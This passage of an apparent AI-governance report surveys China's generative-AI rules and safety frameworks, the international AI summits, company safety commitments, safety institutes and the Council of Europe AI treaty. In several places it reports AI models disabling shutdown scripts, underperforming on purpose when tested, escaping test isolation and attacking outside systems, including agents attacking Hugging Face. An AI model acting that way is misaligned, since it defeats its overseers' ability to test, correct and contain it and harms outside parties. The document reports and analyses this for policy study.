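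This is a good argument against fixing technical details in a statute. Legislators can still pass one that makes the basic duties permanent and lets an agency update the details, as the EU did when it let the Commission change the compute threshold.

The administration's other main argument is competition with China. Trump has said that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because rivals would then pose greater dangers (The Korea Times, *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, 2026). American safety rules would offer little protection if a hostile state gained a large lead in cyberattacks, so the argument has force against an American pause that China did not join. It has much less force against requiring laboratories to report incidents or admit an auditor, which would take little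 time compared with training a frontier model. Being first also does not prevent accidents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, since the agents responsible belonged to one of the leading American laboratories.

Trump also argues that federal law enforcement can catch people who misuse AI. That may work for a criminal who uses a model to steal, but in the July attack no human told the agents to attack the company. Plaintiffs in a California class action claim that OpenAI broke a state law against computer fraud and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models even without a new federal statute. But courts normally act after the damage is done, and a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than it owns.

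## China's rules for generative AI

Unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, China has had binding national rules for generative AI since 15 August 2023, almost a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Seven central government departments, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

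The Measures contain no compute threshold. They cover a public chatbot built on a small model, but not the country's largest model if the laboratory that trained it uses it only internally. Once a company offers a service, regulators can ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithms work.

### Before the launch

A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. These are services that could influence what many people think or do, probably including most public chatbots. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, said providers may have to complete some of these steps before launch.

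The Measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment. In March 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document that specifies how to do so, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard based on that document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

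The company first takes a random sample from each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collecting the data, it samples each source again and then filters everything. In the final check, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.

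To test the model's answers, the company builds four collections:

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden keywords | 10,000 | Weekly |
| Questions that test for unsafe answers | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly |

At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks that the standard lists. In a sample of 1,000 answers, up to 100 could therefore fail, although filters may stop some of those before a user sees them. An answer that damages someone's reputation counts the same in the pass rate as one that promotes terrorism.

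The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question related to politics.

The standard is recommended, not mandatory, according to Tech Jack Solutions. But it is meant to support filing and evaluation, so a company that wants a smooth filing has good reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

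### After the launch

Providers must label generated images and video. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has specified the visible labels and the information hidden in the file. Providers must also keep users' questions confidential, collect no unnecessary personal information, and respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. Under the recommended standard, users should need no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on what they type.

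Providers must take steps to prevent children from becoming addicted to or overreliant on generative AI, and the government has since banned AI partners for minors, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must act against them, for instance by suspending their accounts, and must keep the records and report the illegal use. It may therefore have to give the state questions that it promised users it would keep confidential.

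The Measures set no fines of their own. Regulators apply existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

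### What the tests look for and what they miss

The first eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values". They include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the national image, but also violence, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

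The quotas show which of these risks matter most to the authorities, and political control is clearly a central aim. A company needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no such minimum for the other risks.

The rules nevertheless meet several demands of Western AI ethics researchers, at least on paper. Providers must prevent discrimination, use lawfully obtained data and explain that data to inspectors. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply called for companies to disclose such information to the public, but Chinese providers must disclose it mainly to officials. The rules on data workers cover their training and accuracy, not their pay or the disturbing material they may see.

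The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of human control. A catch-all item for other illegal content might cover instructions for making a weapon. But the tests examine a model's answers, not what it can do with access to a computer, so a model able to break out of a test environment could pass all of them. The Measures would probably also not apply if an unreleased model escaped during testing.

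Open models expose another gap in the rules. Zhao noted that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A developer that also runs a chatbot must still follow the rules for the chatbot.

### Frontier risk enters official guidance

Chinese officials have addressed these dangers in a different kind of document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published in three versions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes how the first two versions dealt with loss of control. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes considerably further.

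| Version | Released | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself; some models have deceived evaluators or escaped from tests |

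In the third version, TC260 thus presents part of the danger as current rather than future. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. It names no company in that passage, but the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

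TC260 also lists risks that few Western safety researchers would include. Among the inherent security risks of AI, it includes countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary. In the framework, TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

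A laboratory that ignored these recommendations would break no law. TC260 can recommend a test for deception, for example, but nobody can punish a company for skipping it unless a further rule requires it. Under the Interim Measures, by contrast, inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, and a provider that refuses to correct a violation can have its service suspended. Zhao pointed out that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but doesn't give outside evaluators the legal right to be present that Dario Amodei has proposed for American laboratories.

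Guidance can at least be revised quickly. TC260 has updated the framework every year, and it added the events of July 2026 to version 3.0 within two months. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration has held back from issuing new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and uses these updates to keep its influence. Companies may also follow TC260's advice because it is so close to the regulator that handles their filings.

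Some of the guidance may become binding. In May 2026 three government departments issued a policy on AI agents, telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The departments listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said users should keep the final decision. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. In August a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

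### The debate among Chinese experts

Well-known Chinese scientists share the fears of Hinton and Bengio. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, was among several Chinese co-authors of their 2024 article in *Science*, which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wants countries to explore recognising one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

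Other experts accept that the danger exists but give it lower priority. CAICT, an influential think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Tse said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern, and they want industry to use it much more.

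The worried scientists' influence on policy is hard to judge. Geopolitechs finds that academic debate has had little effect on recent policymaking. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that many of the country's leading experts on AI policy, testing and standards had worked on the second framework, together with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the government had put frontier safety up for discussion but had not made up its mind, which fits both findings.

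Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment but expect substantial challenges at home. The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, but it is not a regulator that can inspect Chinese laboratories.

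China's leaders have adopted some of the scientists' language. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that wants an international agreement. Such statements make it easier for officials to propose strict rules but do not bind laboratories.

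### China's proposals for the world

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and that people must stay in control of AI. China also opposed exclusive groups of states and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. TC260 wrote its frameworks to carry out this initiative, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

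In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference, where the organisers published an action plan for global governance. Xi promoted the organisation that autumn, although its timetable, leadership and structure were still unclear, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. By September 2026 TC260 listed it among the "authoritative" and open platforms for international cooperation. That month Xi proposed an "Open Source AI for All Initiative" to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to Sinocism's *Xi’s India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI*.

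China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI globally. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 15 September 2026 that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This position serves China's interests because the United States has less control over a United Nations process than over a group of its allies. It also appeals to the many countries that such groups leave out.

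China's Foreign Ministry dismissed that month's American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook", according to SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Amodei had called for a slowdown together with a ban on chip sales to China and limits on copying American models. Those terms would preserve the American lead and might widen it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

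China's objection is a reasonable reply to that package, but it does not explain why tests for deception or escape remain voluntary inside China. The government could make them compulsory without conceding anything to Washington, although doing so would perhaps slow China's AI development somewhat.

Many in the West doubt that China would accept strict limits. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees little willingness in China to make or keep robust safety commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Openly released models add to the concern. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the isolation of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 itself lists open models' unreliable safeguards as an AI risk.

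Chinese officials reply that the most dangerous models are American. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chinese developers add that security teams can inspect open models and adapt them for defence. One good example is Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

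Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change China's position on open releases. But she expects the government would then close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, rather than share what had happened.

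## The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first of four international summits on AI, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China, whose rules on generative AI had taken effect less than three months earlier, attended along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. Later summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in 2027.

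### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley Park summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. All 28 countries and the EU accepted the text, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

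The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to deal with them. They also accepted that their approaches might differ with each country's circumstances and laws, so a government could keep its promise without passing a law.

On the second day, ten countries, the EU and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, met in a smaller group to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to have models tested before and after release and, where they could do so safely, to share the results with other countries where people would use the models. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was not in the group. The practical work began slowly, and in April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many companies were waiting for the British and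 American testers to agree on common procedures.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists some participants' suggestions to turn voluntary commitments into law, let governments test models during training, and treat some models as dangerous until their developers prove them safe. The participants agreed to return to these ideas in Seoul and Paris. They also commissioned a scientific report from Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

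### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. The EU and the ten countries from the Bletchley testing group signed a leaders' declaration that set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China attended in person but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions China's participation but gives no reason why it did not sign.

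At Seoul, ministers described the danger more precisely than the governments had at Bletchley. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The two Seoul texts, both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), do not use the word "catastrophic".

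The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the most concrete task governments set themselves at any of the four meetings. They did not complete it, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

### Paris, February 2025

French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired the third meeting, which had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They supported wider access to the technology, good outcomes for workers, less market concentration and lower environmental costs. They also wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but the statement did not describe what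 a dangerous model might do.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government said it was not clear enough about how global governance would work and did not go far enough on national security. The US government, which had just repealed its own reporting rules, objected to regulation in general. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, and cautioned other leaders against working with authoritarian regimes. His complaint about regulation fits the statement poorly, since it created no rules for companies. The British complaint that it was vague is easier to defend, although the Bletchley text, which Britain had drafted, was not much clearer about governance.

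At the summit, nine governments, along with foundations and companies, backed Current AI, a new foundation with $400 million for public data sets and open tools. Private investors pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, more than 250 times Current AI's funding.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and made development its main subject. Modi hosted Macron, Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the heads of several leading laboratories. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom. The last two had refused to sign the Paris declaration, but none of the main AI powers refused this time.

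The signatories could agree because the text required very little. They supported voluntary projects to spread access to AI, train workers and use the technology in science. On security and trust, they relied largely on voluntary industry measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, so its endorsement did not mean it had become more willing to accept international rules.

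In New Delhi, companies also promised to improve tests in more languages and local settings, and to share aggregated information on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in employment. They did not add to the promises they had made in Seoul about dangerous models.

### How the subject changed

| Summit | Endorsed the main text | Did not endorse it | Treatment of extreme risk | Other main subjects |
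|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | None of those attending | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared science, national policies |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | "Severe risks", with examples | Innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris | 58 countries and several organisations | United States, United Kingdom | General support for safety | Access, jobs, energy, market concentration |
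| New Delhi | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None of the main AI powers | Voluntary measures for security and trust | Development, skills, science |

Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, the main subject shifted from the dangers of the most capable models to concerns that had been secondary at Bletchley. The governments there had mentioned bias, privacy and the gap between rich and poor countries. Many participants had also wanted governments to treat present harms as urgently as frontier risks, and Britain and its partners had announced £80 million for AI projects, mainly in Africa.

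Researchers who study present harms gained attention for jobs, energy use and corporate power. Trade unions and consumer groups played a larger part in Paris than at Bletchley, and the Paris summit launched a project to develop free tools for detecting child abuse material. Lower-income countries gained a say in the agenda, and New Delhi hosted the first summit outside the richer countries. The promise to test in more languages could also have practical value, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. But these commitments were voluntary, like the earlier promises on safety, so a worker who loses a job to automation can't enforce the Paris statement.

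Safety researchers thought governments had wasted time they could not spare. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was also disappointed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who works on AI ethics, was disappointed too, so the complaint did not come only from safety researchers. The strongest evidence for the complaint is that governments abandoned their work on thresholds, which they could have finished while also discussing jobs and inequality in Paris.

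### The companies' promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, and what it would do if a model reached one.

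For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could guide someone with basic training in biology through making a dangerous virus. It would test each new model for this ability, with outside help where appropriate. If a model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights, and judge the remaining risk. If that risk was still above the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

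On paper, the promise to hold back a dangerous model went further than the laws California, New York and Illinois later passed, which do not require developers to do so. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

The deadline was 10 February 2025. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil society tracker found that six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The tracker came from the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, which gave six companies an F. Its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) adds that even the published thresholds were vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

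Four more companies had joined by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, and a later copy adds Nvidia's. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, and six had published nothing comparable. Those six included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which still had no framework later that year, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

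### What the frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

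The scores depend heavily on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that favours this style of risk management, and one of them led the work that proposed it. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, that scoring involves judgement, and that a document may not reflect what a company does. A careful company would therefore score badly if its framework lacked detail.

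They scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity, although the signatories in Seoul had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as a pause, so an outsider cannot show that a company broke its promise.

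Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, and that several measured risk by comparison with their competitors. If each company may relax its standards when another does, all of them can end up with weaker standards without any of them planning it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update by Bengio's team, cites research showing that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments best on watermarks and similar labels, and worst on protecting model weights.

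### When Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic scored highest in both assessments, and its policy had included a promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit, it replaced that policy with one that no longer commits it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. The company argued that stopping alone, while less careful developers continued, could leave the world less safe.

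It is unclear whether this broke the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks makes no exception for a company with close rivals. But the signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve" if they published their reasons, and Anthropic did so. A company could read that clause as permission to change any part of the promise, while a critic could say that it covers only the methods for keeping it. The governments had appointed nobody to decide between these readings, and Anthropic faced no penalty.

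Anthropic's reasoning is partly convincing, because a pause by one company does little if its rivals catch up within months. Employees across the industry made the same point in their "Pacing the Frontier" statement that July. But companies made the promise for situations in which keeping it would hurt them. If competition is a good enough reason to drop it, outsiders can rely only on the few companies that are well ahead to keep it.

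### The AI safety institutes

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and at the Bletchley summit it turned the taskforce into the first AI safety institute. The United States created its own institute the same month, inside the standards agency NIST, but gave it only $10 million in early 2024. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada also set up institutes in 2024.

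In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link AI safety institutes in an international network, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*. The United States chaired the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

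A network is useful because test results depend heavily on the testers' methods. A model may fail a hacking task with one set of tools and pass it with another, or refuse a request in English and comply in another language. If institutes run the same tests and compare their methods, each can better judge the others' results. In July 2025 the members jointly tested AI agents on cybersecurity and on whether the agents leaked sensitive information.

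By then both founding institutes had new names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, which observers took as a sign that it would not cover bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute, which had first chaired the network, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also told the centre to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so part of the centre's job was now to oppose rules that other members of the network might want to write.

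The American centre has continued to test models for national security risks since the change. In October 2026 the administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. It now mainly compares testing methods and shares good practice. This work is useful, but the network cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. China is not a member.

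### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's report may be the most lasting result of the summits. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley and published an interim version before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Academics write the text and answer comments from an advisory panel representing the participating countries and organisations.

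The writers decide what goes into the International AI Safety Report, unlike the best-known reports on climate change, whose summaries government delegates approve line by line. A government therefore can't delete an inconvenient finding about AI, but it also hasn't accepted the findings, so it can ignore them more easily. The US government withheld its support from the 2026 edition. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy, which makes it easier for governments with different laws to use.

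Where experts disagree, the writers describe the range of opinion and do not calculate an average. In the first edition, they wrote that future progress could be slow or extremely rapid. On loss of control, they reported that some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. This avoids the false precision of a single figure, but it gives little help to a minister who must decide how much to spend on the risk.

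Bengio and his co-authors also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait, it may be too late to prevent the damage. Much of the argument between the ethics and safety traditions is about which of these mistakes is worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI had improved most in mathematics, programming and unsupervised work, but still failed at some simple tasks. It also found growing evidence of harm from deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because the developers could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

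The report also found that models had become better at recognising when they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, which is a problem for every institute in the network. According to the report, existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. It described safeguards as improved but not reliable alone, so developers need several layers of them.

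### What the summits built, and why it was not binding

The meetings produced a report that governments on both sides of the dispute can use, a group of public bodies that know how to test models, and a shared expectation that developers should publish safety frameworks. No company had published such a framework before September 2023. Some companies would have written them anyway, but the deadline set in Seoul probably made the others act sooner, since several frameworks appeared within days of the Paris summit.

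The summits did not produce binding duties partly because no government had given them that task. They had no permanent secretariat to continue unfinished work between meetings, and each host could choose new priorities. When France did so, nobody had the job of insisting on the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The ITU considers the series more structured than it was at the start, but its regular schedule still leaves nobody responsible for the previous meeting's promises.

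The hosts also had limited authority over the companies. Nine of the sixteen original signatories in Seoul were American. Only Naver and Samsung had their headquarters in Britain or South Korea, although Google's DeepMind laboratory was based in London. The two governments could collect promises from the other companies, but the US government was better placed to enforce them and did not want to after January 2025.

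Wider membership also meant weaker commitments. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU could plan joint tests only by leaving out China and most of the world. Nearly 90 countries and organisations could endorse the New Delhi text because it required so little of them. A small group might have written stricter rules, but those rules would not have bound Chinese developers.

On the day the companies signed in Seoul, Bengio said that their voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Some such measures now exist. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories with the most capable models to give the AI Office a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. China has no equivalent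 law for the three Chinese companies that made the same commitment.

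## The Council of Europe convention, the G7 code and the United Nations

Alongside the summits, governments also worked on AI through longer-lasting international bodies. The Council of Europe wrote a treaty, the G7 group of seven rich democracies wrote a code of conduct for developers, and the United Nations created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting open to every state. Only the treaty can create legal duties, and it is not yet in force.

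### What the convention requires

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's members had spent two years negotiating it with the European Union and 11 outside states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce the risks, keep records on systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and give those people a way to complain. The treaty does not itself ban any use of AI, but each party must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

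A framework convention sets aims and lets each party decide how to meet them under its own laws. For example, if a welfare office's software wrongly marked a family as likely fraudsters, the state would have to ensure that the family could get enough information to contest the result and could take the case to an authority with power to act. The state could do this through a new AI law or existing administrative law.

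### Companies, security and research

The convention fully covers public bodies and the companies that act for them. For all other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise between the EU, which wanted companies covered, and the United States and some of its allies, which did not.

States must declare which option they have chosen by the time they ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what companies there must already do. Ukraine chose other measures but did not describe them.

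A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with other international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If the treaty had been in force in July 2026 and the United States had been a party to it, these clauses would have given the country few duties over the attack on Hugging Face. The research exclusion might not have applied, because the test affected outsiders. But OpenAI is a private company, so Washington could have chosen "other appropriate measures" and argued that its existing law against hacking was enough. If the agents had escaped from a military laboratory, the treaty would not have applied.

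### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five non-European states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved the step by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

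The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. For example, a fifth ratification on 10 December 2026 would bring the treaty into effect on 1 April 2027.

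Even if every state joined, the convention would do little about frontier risk. It sets no compute threshold and requires no tests for dangerous abilities. Parties report on their own compliance to a conference of the other parties, which has no inspectors. A government could argue that a catastrophe would violate the right to life and use the treaty's risk assessment duty to justify testing frontier models, but the treaty would leave that decision to each government. The treaty suits the ethics tradition much better, because it gives people harmed by systems in use a basis for challenging the state.

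### The Hiroshima code and the OECD reports

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started that May as the group's chair.

The G7 code lists eleven actions. Developers should test their models before and after release, partly with outside experts, and publish what the models can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, protect model weights, label synthetic media, and respect privacy and copyright. They should look for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias and disinformation. The code's text deals with frontier risk much more directly than the treaty's, but the code is voluntary and does not define how much risk is too much.

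In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, handle incidents, label content and fund safety research. They also explain who inside the company is responsible. The OECD publishes the answers online. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

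No independent body checks the answers, and the OECD does not audit companies or test their models, so a developer can write that outside experts examined a system without giving the results. The scheme is still useful because every company answers the same questions, and an employee or a journalist can compare the answers with what the company does. It works best for practices that outsiders can see, such as labelling, and worst for internal security, where the July 2026 attack began.

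### Two resolutions in the General Assembly

In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI. The United States led the March resolution and China led the July one. Both passed without a vote, leave out military uses and are non-binding.

| | March 2024, led by the United States | July 2024, led by China |
|---|---|---|
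| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that supports development | Help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity |
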